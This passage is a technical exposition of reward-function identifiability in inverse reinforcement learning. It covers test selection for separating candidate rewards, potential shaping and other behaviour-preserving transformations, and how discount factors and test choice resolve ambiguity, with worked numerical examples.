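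Without positivity, an investigator may take too long to move from a wrong leading hypothesis to the true one, or may never do so. Chernoff's rule chooses tests according to which hypothesis leads, however weak that lead is. Early on, the leading hypothesis is often wrong, and the tests chosen for it may provide little evidence about the true one. Nitinawarat and colleagues explain that positivity limits this problem because even a badly chosen test then provides some evidence against a wrong leading hypothesis.

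The robot example becomes an extreme case if the investigator replaces the mixture with a single best room. Suppose candidate 3 is true. After one trial in room A, candidates 2 and 3 are tied, and the program treats candidate 2 as the leader because it has the lower number. Neither room separates candidate 2 from both alternatives, so both rooms score zero. If the program breaks this tie by choosing the first room, it will use room A forever and never identify candidate 3.

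The published repairs add tests that do not depend on the leader. Chernoff suggested occasionally using a test or mixture of tests that discriminates between every pair of hypotheses, for example in rounds 1, 4, 9 and 16. Nitinawarat and colleagues pick a test uniformly at random in rounds whose spacing grows geometrically. If the spacing doubled each time, this would affect only about ten of the first thousand rounds, but their proof needs slower growth. Naghshvar and Javidi begin with a phase that separates all pairs, and start testing the leader only once confidence in it reaches a set level. All these plans have the same first-order performance as Chernoff's original plan.

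No repair works if the last condition also fails. Suppose candidates 1 and 2 are equivalent and candidate 1 is true. The data are always equally probable under both, so the ratio between leader and runner-up cannot reach 1/c while candidate 1 leads, and the procedure never stops on the correct answer. If the investigator forces a decision, the error probabilities under the two candidates add up to at least 100%, so one or both must be at least 50%.

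The matrix also helps with planning when its entries are small but positive. For plans with a fixed number of tests n, Nitinawarat and colleagues prove that the error probability cannot fall faster than about exp(−mn). Here m is the smallest off-diagonal entry when the matrix measures separation by Chernoff information, which determines how fast the error probability falls in a test between two hypotheses. If m is 0.01, reaching a 1% error probability takes about 460 tests, even with the best adaptive plan.

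### Zeros that come from the calculation

A zero in the matrix can result from a flaw in the calculation. For example, the separation measure may ignore the relevant difference, as can happen with the distance based only on means in Ward and colleagues' method. The zeros can still form tidy blocks, so their pattern doesn't reveal the problem. The investigator should recompute each zero entry with a measure that is zero only for identical distributions, such as total variation. If the predicted behaviour is too complicated for that, the investigator can simulate it under both candidates and train a classifier to tell the two sets of simulations apart. Accuracy reliably above chance on new simulations shows that the predictions differ.

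An optimiser can also get stuck where the separation is flat. In the one-step game, the separation between candidates 1 and 3 is 0.09m², where m is the position of the marker, and its slope at m = 0 is zero. A search that starts there and follows the slope stays there and returns a separation of zero. Ward and colleagues' procedure can get stuck at m = 0 for the same reason.

If the agent is assumed to choose optimally, the separation often has large flat regions, because predicted behaviour changes in jumps. Suppose that under one candidate the agent will work an extra hour for any positive wage, and under another only for more than 30 dollars. Both predict that it accepts at 49, 50 and 51 dollars, so the separation is zero at all three wages and a local search starting at 50 finds no improvement. The separation is 1 at every wage between 0 and 30 dollars.

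The investigator can check for this by starting the search from many points or by trying a coarse grid over the whole test class. The investigator can also search with a noisy behavioural model first. With Boltzmann choice and β = 0.05 per dollar, the candidates' acceptance probabilities differ by 0.19 at 50 dollars, 0.32 at 30 dollars and 0.36 at 15 dollars. The search can follow this increase to 15 dollars, where the investigator can return to the original model and find a separation of 1.

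Simulation error can also produce a zero score. If investigators cannot calculate the predicted behaviour exactly, they estimate it from rollouts, which are simulated runs of an agent with the candidate reward function. Suppose the agent takes a detour in 1% of runs under candidate 1 and never does under candidate 2. With 50 rollouts per candidate, there is a 60% chance that no detour appears, so that the estimated separation is exactly zero. With 300 rollouts per candidate, the chance is about 5%.

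Too few rollouts can also hide a true zero. If two equivalent candidates both predict a fair coin toss, 100 rollouts of each will typically show a difference of about 0.06 by chance. The problem is worse in the matrix because each entry is a maximum over tests. Over a thousand tests like this one, the largest chance difference will usually exceed 0.2. The investigator should therefore use fresh rollouts to re-estimate the separation on the test that gave the maximum.

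Rollouts can show that a separation is probably below some value, but no number of them can prove that it is exactly zero. *Multi-Stage Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Clustered Hypotheses* (2025) assumes that every divergence is either zero or above a known threshold. An investigator who can justify this kind of assumption can calculate how many rollouts are enough. For example, if the behaviour has two outcomes and the separation is either 0 or at least 0.1, about 1,800 rollouts per candidate put a cut-off of 0.05 three standard errors from both 0 and 0.1. Without such an assumption, only an exact calculation or an algebraic check can establish that the separation is zero.

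### A constant reward in the list

A reward function that gives the same number at every step makes every policy optimal in an environment that never ends, because every policy then has the same return. (If the agent can end the run early, a constant is no longer neutral. A positive one favours staying in, and a negative one favours leaving.)

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why experiments cannot rule out a constant reward. They let the investigator observe an optimal agent in a series of environments and keep every reward function under which all the observed policies are optimal. The constant reward stays in this set whatever the agent does. No algorithm is guaranteed to recognise a constant reward when it is the true one, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like an agent that pursues green doors.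 An algorithm that answered "constant" in that case would be wrong about the agent that does pursue them. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

The constant candidate's effect on the matrix depends on how the investigator treats ties. If the separation of two candidates is the smallest distance between any optimal behaviour under one and any optimal behaviour under the other, the constant candidate has a whole row of zeros, even if every other pair has a positive entry. These zeros do not form a block, because the constant candidate matches candidates that don't match each other. If the investigator instead assumes that an indifferent agent chooses at random, the zeros can disappear. In a room with two doors, an agent with a constant reward would choose each door half the time, so the constant candidate's separation from the green-door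 candidate is 0.5. Boltzmann choice has this effect automatically, because every action has an advantage of zero under a constant reward.

The investigator can check for this cause by computing the advantages under the suspect candidate. If they are zero for every action in every state of every environment, the candidate is indifferent throughout the test class, even if its reward function doesn't look constant. The investigator can then give the candidate an explicit random prediction or leave it out when choosing tests.

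### Queries with identical options

Replacing a stalled criterion with a different one can cause the opposite problem, where a worthless test gets the highest possible score. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found this in a popular method for learning people's preferences. A robot shows a person K trajectories and asks which is best. The method, called volume removal, favours questions whose answers are expected to rule out as much of the space of possible reward functions as possible. If P̄(q) is the probability of answer q averaged over the candidate reward functions, the score of a question is

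1 − Σ P̄(q)², summed over the K answers.

This is largest, at 1 − 1/K, when all answers are equally likely on average. If a question offers K copies of the same trajectory, the person can only pick at random, so the question reaches this maximum even though the answer gives no information about the person's preferences.

With two options, volume removal gives the identical pair a score of ½. It gives the same score to an excellent question, where half the candidates firmly predict one answer and half firmly predict the other. Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, is zero for the identical pair, its lowest possible value, and one bit for the excellent question. Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal had worked in practice only because its optimisers tend to stop at local optima, which can be better questions than the global one. Even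 then, it can produce nearly trivial questions, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), a later paper on choosing several questions at once, adopts information gain for this reason.

A high score for a question whose pairwise separations are all zero indicates this problem, so the investigator should compute those separations for any test the program selects. Information gain also provides a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its information gain and prove that the robot should stop exactly when the largest difference is negative. If only equivalent candidates remain, every question has zero gain, so the robot stops if questions have any positive cost.

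### Symptoms, checks and remedies

The investigator should rule out calculation errors before treating a zero entry as equivalence. In the table, "matrix" means the matrix of pairwise maxima without its diagonal.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the matrix, forming blocks | Equivalent candidates | Compare full predicted distributions, or check algebraically | Merge the candidates or widen the test class |
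| No zeros in the matrix, but every test scores zero | No single test separates all pairs | Compute the score of the best mixture | Run several tests, or build one with more outcomes |
| Zero entry, but simulated behaviour differs | Separation measure ignores the difference | Recompute with total variation | Change the measure |
| Zero entry that depends on where the search starts | Flat region | Try many starting points or a grid | Search with a noisier behavioural model first |
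| Zero entry that depends on the number of rollouts | Too few rollouts | Repeat with fresh rollouts | Use more rollouts or calculate exactly |
| One whole row of zeros, other entries positive | Constant reward | See whether all advantages are zero | Assume random choice, or leave the candidate out |
| High score, but the chosen query separates no pair | Criterion favours unpredictable answers | See whether the options are identical | Use information gain |

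## Which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged

An investigator can show that two candidate reward functions are equivalent without running or simulating any tests, by finding a change that turns one into the other and proving that this change never affects behaviour. Skalse and colleagues list such changes for several kinds of observation. Their theorems apply to a single environment with finitely many states and actions, a known discount factor and unlimited data. Observing the agent in a second environment, or under a different discount factor, can distinguish some of the reward functions that these theorems treat as equivalent.

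### The invariance partition

Skalse and colleagues treat an observation as a function f from a reward function R to data f(R), such as the agent's whole policy or a ranking of trajectories. With unlimited observation, we can learn f(R) exactly but nothing more about R.

Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Every reward function belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition, which Skalse and colleagues call the invariance partition of f. An investigator who can observe only the output of f cannot distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

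Most groups are infinite, so Skalse and colleagues describe them by the changes that connect their members. An observation determines the reward function "up to" a set of changes if two reward functions give the same data exactly when some change in the set turns one into the other. An investigator may therefore treat two candidates as one if a change in the set connects them; otherwise, enough data will separate them.

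### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, introduced in the background section, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. A terminal state, where a run ends, must have a potential of zero.

In an invented environment, the agent starts at A. The action "left" ends the run and gives a reward of 1. The action "right" gives a reward of 0 and leads to B, where the only action is an exit that gives a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 1 for going left and 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for going right. The table shows the effect of shaping with potentials of 3 at A, 5 at B and 0 at the end.

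| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, from A to the end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |
| Right, from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exit, from B to the end | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −3 |

Going left now has a return of −2, and going right has a return of 1.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.2. Both returns have fallen by 3, which is the potential of the starting state, so the gap between them is still 0.8. The two reward functions look quite different, because the original rewards the agent for leaving through B, while the new one rewards it for arriving at B and punishes it for leaving.

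The proof for the general case adds up the shaping terms along a trajectory. After n steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

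If the run ends at sₙ, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If the run never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero, because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. Either way, shaping changes the return of the whole trajectory by −Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence this amount, because it depends only on where the trajectory starts. Every policy's expected return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and each action's advantage is unchanged. Optimal policies stay optimal, and a policy that was 0.3 short of the best return is still 0.3 short. A Boltzmann-rational agent also behaves as before, because its choices depend only on advantages.

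Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had established a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues wanted a safe way to guide a learning program with extra rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on their paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point on every round trip and does better by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Shaping with a potential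 that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal also subtracts 3 points for a step back, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer assumes more about the environment. This limits which additions are safe in general, but many other changes are harmless in one known environment. For example, raising the exit reward at B from 2 to 5 is not potential shaping, but "right" is still the best action at A.

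### Other changes

Skalse and colleagues need several further kinds of change to describe what observations reveal.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the change from dollars to cents.

**S′-redistribution** changes how the reward depends on the next state S′ but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. Suppose a robot that tries to cross a slippery bridge reaches the far bank 80% of the time and falls into the water 20% of the time. Candidate 1 gives a reward of 1 for the attempt, whatever happens. Candidate 2 gives 0 for reaching the bank and 5 for falling in. The expected reward of trying is 1 under both, so they predict the same decisions about whether to cross, although only candidate 2 describes a robot that likes falling into water. The two are equivalent only while the chance of falling in is 20%.

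**A mask** changes the rewards for some set of steps in any way. The two sets that matter here are impossible steps, which the environment gives a probability of zero, and unreachable steps, which the agent cannot get to from any starting state. For example, an agent's behaviour can't reveal what it would have earned in a room it cannot enter.

**An optimality-preserving transformation** is any change from R₁ to R₂ that keeps the same set of optimal actions in every state. Formally, there must be a function Ψ on states for which

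E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the value function of the new reward function. This gives a recipe for constructing equivalent candidates. Choose any values for the states, give the optimal actions exactly the reward needed to reach those values, and give every other action less. In the A/B environment, choose a value of 10 for A and 4 for B. The exit must then pay 4 and "right" must pay 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4, while "left" can pay anything below 10. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases.

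### What each observation determines

The next table lists the main results, and its last column applies them to the A/B environment, where x is the reward for "left", y the reward for "right" and z the reward for the exit. The true values are x = 1, y = 0 and z = 2. A fragment is any finite stretch of a trajectory, including one with no steps. A complete trajectory begins in a starting state. In a noisy comparison, a judge prefers the second of two trajectories with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are their returns. A noiseless judge always prefers the higher return. The investigator knows β in every case, and the last column uses β = 1.

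| Observation | Changes that leave it the same | What it reveals about x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies, or one policy that takes every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | y + 0.9z > x |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | y + 0.9z − x = 0.8 |
| Trajectories from either of these noisy policies | The same, and masks of unreachable steps | y + 0.9z − x = 0.8 |
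| Trajectories from an optimal policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the optimal actions the same in the states the agent visits | y + 0.9z > x |
| The returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and masks of unreachable steps | x = 1 and y + 0.9z = 1.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in the starting states, and masks of unreachable steps | y + 0.9z − x = 0.8 |
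| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masks of impossible steps | x = 1, y = 0 and z = 2 |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least shaping with equal potentials in the starting states, positive scaling, and masks of unreachable steps | y + 0.9z > x |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and masks of impossible steps; sometimes more | y = 0 and 0 < x < 0.9z |
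| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in the starting states, positive scaling, and masks of unreachable steps | y + 0.9z > x |

The words "at least" mark observations for which the theorem gives no exact answer that covers every environment.

The second row includes a model that the earlier examples did not use, the maximum-causal-entropy agent. It maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, which is 1/β times the entropy of its choice at each step, so it values having options. Suppose B had two exits, each with a reward of 2. At β = 1, the second exit would raise the value of B from 2 to 2 + log 2, or about 2.69, and the agent would go right about 81% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational agent would still go right about 69% of the time. The two models make different predictions, but the same changes to the reward function leave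 both sets of predictions unchanged. Shaping does not affect the entropy bonus, which depends only on the policy, so it shifts each policy's return plus bonus by −Φ(s₀), just as it shifts the return alone.

### Why noise can help

A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward function than an optimal agent's does. In the A/B environment, optimal choice shows only that going right is better. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the agent goes right 69% of the time, and this frequency also shows that going right is better by 0.8.

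The noise is informative because its size depends on the reward. If the agent instead took the best action 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise, it would go right 95% of the time whether the gap was 0.8 or 800, so the investigator would learn only which action is best.

Comparisons work the same way. If a noisy judge with β = 1 prefers the exit at B to a fragment with no steps 88% of the time, the reward for the exit is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. The investigator can recover the reward for every possible step this way. A noiseless judge would reveal only that the exit reward is positive.

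How much a noiseless judge reveals about the reward function depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, so the judge reports a tie. Only positive scaling preserves this tie. In their other example, the agent receives a single positive reward and then nothing, and the size of that reward doesn't affect the judge's answers.

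Comparisons between individual outcomes can leave the best policy unknown. Suppose an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 3 or nothing, after which the run ends. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 1.5, the toss would be worth 0.75 and the agent should decline. In both cases, a noiseless judge who compares individual outcomes ranks the prize above 1 and 1 above nothing. Asking the judge to compare the toss itself with the certain reward shows which the agent should choose, because the judge must then weigh the prize by its probability.

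S′-redistribution appears only in the rows about policies. An agent acts before it knows which state will follow, so its policy depends on the average reward over possible next states. A judge sees the outcome, so redistribution can change the judge's preferences. In the bridge example, a judge who applies candidate 2 prefers the trajectory that ends in the water, while one who applies candidate 1 is indifferent if nothing else of value follows.

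Some investigators rule out S′-redistribution by considering only reward functions that depend on the state and action. Under this restriction, some potential shaping is usually still possible, and all of it is if transitions are deterministic. Economists who study sequential choices rule out the remaining shaping by also assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits it to Magnac and Thesmar. Shaping that leaves these known rewards unchanged must satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S′)] in every state, where the expectation is over the anchor action's outcomes. The largest absolute value of Φ is then at most γ times itself, so Φ is zero in every state.

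In the A/B environment, an investigator who knows that the reward is 1 for "left" and 2 for the exit can work out from the gap of 0.8 that the reward for "right" is 0. But the agent's choices cannot confirm the two rewards the investigator started from. An investigator who wrongly assumed that the exit's reward is 0 would conclude that the reward for "right" is 1.8, and would predict the agent's behaviour in this environment equally well.

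### Scale and temperature

Positive scaling is missing from the row for noisy policies because the investigator knows β. Multiplying all the rewards in the A/B environment by 10 raises the gap between the two actions from 0.8 to 8. An optimal agent goes right in either case. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 goes right with probability

1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69 before the change, and 1/(1 + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.9997 after it.

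An investigator who doesn't know β can't tell from behaviour whether the rewards have been rescaled, because a Boltzmann policy depends only on the product of β and the advantages. An agent with rewards ten times as large and β = 0.1 goes right 69% of the time, just like the original agent with β = 1.

The same holds for a maximum-causal-entropy agent. Multiplying its whole objective, including the entropy bonus, by c does not change which policy is best, but it turns R into cR and β into β/c.

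With β unknown, a single choice between two actions reveals no more about the rewards than optimal choice does. The investigator knows only that β times the gap is 0.8, and any positive gap satisfies this for some β. Further choices restore some of the information. Suppose the agent at A can also go down, which ends the run with a reward of 1.4. The log-odds are 0.4β for "right" over "down" and 0.8β for "right" over "left". The second is twice the first for every β, so the investigator learns that the reward gap between "right" and "left" is twice the gap between "right" and "down", but not the size of either gap.

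Researchers often fix the scale by convention. Kang sets the weight on entropy to 1, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Rewards are then measured in units of the agent's noise. This is harmless when predicting one agent in one environment, but it can mislead comparisons between two agents. If one has an estimated gap of 8 and the other a gap of 0.8, the first may care ten times as much about the outcome, or it may simply make fewer mistakes.

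Behavioural models can also be equivalent to each other. Economists commonly assume that people always choose the best action, but that each action's reward includes a random amount the investigator cannot see. Kang shows that if these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution with suitable parameters, the predicted trajectories are exactly those of a maximum-causal-entropy agent. An investigator therefore cannot determine from any record of states and actions whether the agent is randomising or responding to hidden influences.

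If the investigator also allows β to be negative, even the direction of the agent's preference is in doubt. An agent with β = −1 tends to choose the worse action. If the sign of every reward in the A/B environment is reversed, this agent goes right 69% of the time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. A program that learns the reward function and the behavioural model together, from one stream of data and with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. The investigator therefore needs some information from outside the data about how the agent chooses.

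### Rewards that depend only on the prompt

For a language model, suppose the prompt p is the state and the completion c is the action. Developers often train such a model to earn a high reward r(p, c) while staying close to a reference model. They subtract a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model's distribution over completions. The best policy under this objective is

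π(c | p) = π_ref(c | p) exp(r(p, c)/λ) / Z(p),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(p) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Here λ works like 1/β, so doubling both λ and the reward leaves the policy the same.

Adding f(p), any function of the prompt alone, to the reward doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies both the numerator for every completion and Z(p) by exp(f(p)/λ). It doesn't change comparisons between two completions of the same prompt either, because a noisy judge's preference depends on r(p, c₁) − r(p, c₂), where f(p) cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) states both results.

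Suppose candidate 1 assigns a reward of 1 to a polite answer and 0 to a rude one. Candidate 2 assigns the same rewards, plus 5 whenever the question is about cooking. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and λ = 1, both candidates predict a polite answer 73% of the time, whatever the subject. The investigator therefore cannot tell from single answers whether the model values being asked about cooking. In a longer conversation, where an answer can steer the user towards another question about food, the two candidates may predict different behaviour.

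This ambiguity is a case of potential shaping. A conversation with one prompt and one completion has a single step, and shaping adds −Φ(p) to its reward because the end has a potential of zero. Setting Φ(p) = −f(p) gives the prompt-only change. When λ is known, no other change leaves the policy the same, at least for completions that the reference model can produce. This follows from a lemma about exponential choice rules, in which Skalse and colleagues prove that adding numbers to the options leaves the probabilities unchanged only if every option receives the same number.

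Comparisons across prompts reveal more, because the extra 5 affects the comparison when a judge compares a polite answer about cooking with a polite answer about tax. This is why the rows for comparisons of complete trajectories allow shaping only when every starting state has the same potential.

An investigator can also treat each token, or piece of text, as a separate step. Shaping can then change when reward arrives within an answer. One candidate reward function might give 1 at the end of any answer that contains an apology, while another gives 1 as soon as the apology appears. Without discounting, shaping turns the first into the second if the potential is 1 for every unfinished answer that already contains an apology and 0 otherwise. Both give the same total for every complete answer, so a model that maximises this total behaves the same under both.

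### Adding a constant

In an environment that never ends, adding the same number k to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, because it is potential shaping with Φ = k/(γ − 1) in every state. With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere, and shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1 to the reward at each step.

This argument fails if runs can end, because a terminal state must have a potential of zero. In the A/B environment, going left takes one step and going right takes two. Adding k to every step changes the returns to 1 + k for left and 1.8 + 1.9k for right, so going right returns 0.8 + 0.9k more than going left. With k = −1, going left returns 0 and going right returns −0.1, so an optimal agent switches to going left.

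Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves behaviour unchanged if every run has the same number of steps, or if the agent keeps receiving the constant forever after the run ends. An investigator therefore has to check how the environment handles the end of a run before treating two reward functions that differ by such a constant as equivalent. For a language model, adding a constant to the reward for each completion has no effect, because every completion of a given prompt gains the same amount. A constant added for each token favours longer answers if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. At 0.01 per token, an answer that is 300 tokens longer receives 3 more in reward.

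### Agents that are still learning

The theorems describe an agent that has settled on a policy. While an agent is still learning, shaping can change what it does, which is why designers use it. Klassen notes that if each state's potential equals its optimal value, the optimal values of the shaped problem are all zero, which makes learning easy. In the A/B environment these potentials are 1.8 and 2, and the shaped rewards are −0.8 for "left", 0 for "right" and 0 for the exit. An agent that has just started learning and looks only at the next reward would go right under these rewards, but left under the original rewards of 1 and 0.

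This doesn't always let the investigator separate the two reward functions. Many learning programs keep an estimate of the value of each action and update it after each step. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards that has the potentials added to its initial estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically throughout learning. An investigator may be able to detect shaping from early mistakes if they know the initial estimates. Otherwise, they cannot tell a shaped reward from a different starting point, just as they cannot tell larger rewards from less noise without knowing β.

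### When the behavioural model is wrong

Each equivalence also depends on the behavioural model being right. Skalse and Abate note that most models of human choice assume exponential discounting, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, but that behavioural research suggests people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly. With hyperbolic weights, the intermediate potentials in the telescoping sum do not generally cancel as they do with exponential weights, so two candidates that differ by shaping can predict different behaviour.

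Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far an agent's policy can depart from each standard behavioural model before an investigator draws wrong conclusions about the reward function. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. An investigator who has proved two candidate reward functions equivalent under one model should therefore repeat the check under any other model the agent might plausibly follow.

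## How the range of available tests decides what is equivalent

An investigator who has found two equivalent candidates can end the stall by treating them as a single hypothesis or by widening the test class with a new kind of environment or query until some test separates them. Adding tests can split an equivalence class, but it cannot make two candidates equivalent if an existing test already separates them. The choice depends on whether a separating test exists and whether the investigator can run it.

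### Ambiguity that no experiment removes

Amin and Singh ask what would remain ambiguous if the investigator could run every possible experiment. They assume the agent chooses optimally and its reward depends only on the state. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove this happens only when one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. On four states, for example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same goal.

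Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational, and they also include the constant reward function in this category. They call all other ambiguity experimental, meaning that the environments tried so far do not separate the candidates but another environment would.

Once both reward functions are rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the agent's choices can reveal any remaining difference between them. If the functions disagree about which state is worst or best, a choice between two states is enough to tell them apart. Suppose instead that they agree on both, but the first values some middle state at 0.4 and the second values it at 0.6. The investigator can then offer the agent a choice between that state and an even chance of the best or the worst state. This gamble is worth 0.5 under both functions, so the agent takes the gamble under the first function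 and the middle state under the second.

Amin and Singh's method for finding the reward function uses the same two kinds of choice. It works only if the investigator can set any transition probabilities.

1. The investigator finds the best state with a knockout tournament. In each pair of states, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. With d states, one environment can hold d/2 pairs, and each experiment halves the number of contenders. A second tournament finds the worst state.
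2. The investigator makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the state is worth at most 1 − α, and the investigator tries a larger α. If it stays, the investigator tries a smaller one. This binary search runs on all the states at once.

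The number of environments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough, with seven for each tournament and six for the gambles.

### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Few investigators can set transition probabilities freely. For those who must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm. It tracks the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour so far, then picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from that set, whichever remaining reward function is true and whichever optimal policy the agent follows.

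This criterion scores the whole set instead of the worst-separated pair, so one equivalent pair does not make every score zero. It also avoids the fault Bıyık and colleagues found in average-case volume removal. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every policy is optimal under every reward function, so the guaranteed removal is zero.

Suppose the best possible strategy can guarantee to remove a volume V in n experiments. The greedy algorithm comes within ε of V after n ln(V/ε) experiments, so it needs at most about 4.6n experiments to get within 1% of V. The proof relies on the fact that an experiment never removes more volume late in a sequence than it would have removed earlier.

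Amin and Singh test the algorithm in simulated mazes, where the investigator can move only the walls. In one illustration, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y that it passes on the way. A maze where x is 11 steps away and y is four can distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that values y might stop there. If the agent does stop at y, and it stays wherever it settles and has a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

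The main experiment used grids of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Amin and Singh measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Best method that chose mazes at random | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy algorithm | 16 | 0.97 |
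| Greedy algorithm | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the reward on the five lesser squares, so it can obscure the difference between such a square and an empty one, while an error of 0.27 is too small to do that. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because further typical random mazes added no new information. The greedy algorithm did this well even though it considered only ten sampled mazes in each round.

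### Changing the discount factor

The investigator can sometimes tell which test to add from the transformation that turns one candidate reward function into the other. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, so a test at a different discount factor can distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones. In the A/B environment, the original rewards for "left", "right" and the exit are 1, 0 and 2, and the shaped rewards are −2, 1.5 and −3. The table gives the return for each choice at A.

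| Discount factor | Original, left | Original, right | Shaped, left | Shaped, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | −2 | −1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | −2 | 0.3 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the two choices is the same under both reward functions, as before. At 0.4, an optimal agent goes left under the original function and right under the shaped one, because the shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to compute them. B has a potential of 5, so shaping adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward for going right and subtracts 5 from the exit reward. At 0.4, that subtraction lowers the value of going right by only 0.4 × 5 = 2, for a net gain of 2.5.

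An optimal agent's behavior distinguishes the two candidate reward functions at any discount factor below 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational agent's behavior distinguishes them at any discount factor other than 0.9, because the two candidates then produce different gaps between the values of its actions.

With Boltzmann choice and a known β, a second discount factor can also reveal some of the rewards. If x, y and z are the rewards for "left", "right" and the exit, the agent's choices at A reveal y − x + γz, which is 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and −0.2 at γ = 0.4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.5z = 1, so z is 2 and y − x is −1. No further discount factor can reveal x and y separately, because adding the same number to both never affects the choice. An environment in which B leads back to A would reveal them if rewards depend only on the state and action, because the value of returning to A depends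 on the size of x and y.

Investigators can rarely set an agent's discount factor directly, but they may be able to imitate a lower one by ending runs at random. Suppose the agent knows that a run that reaches B has a 5/9 chance of ending before the agent can use the exit. At A, the exit reward then has a weight of 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4. This separates the two candidates only if neither rewards or penalizes being cut off. If the shaped candidate also gives −5 for being cut off at B, the potentials cancel again and the two remain equivalent.

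### Changing the transition probabilities

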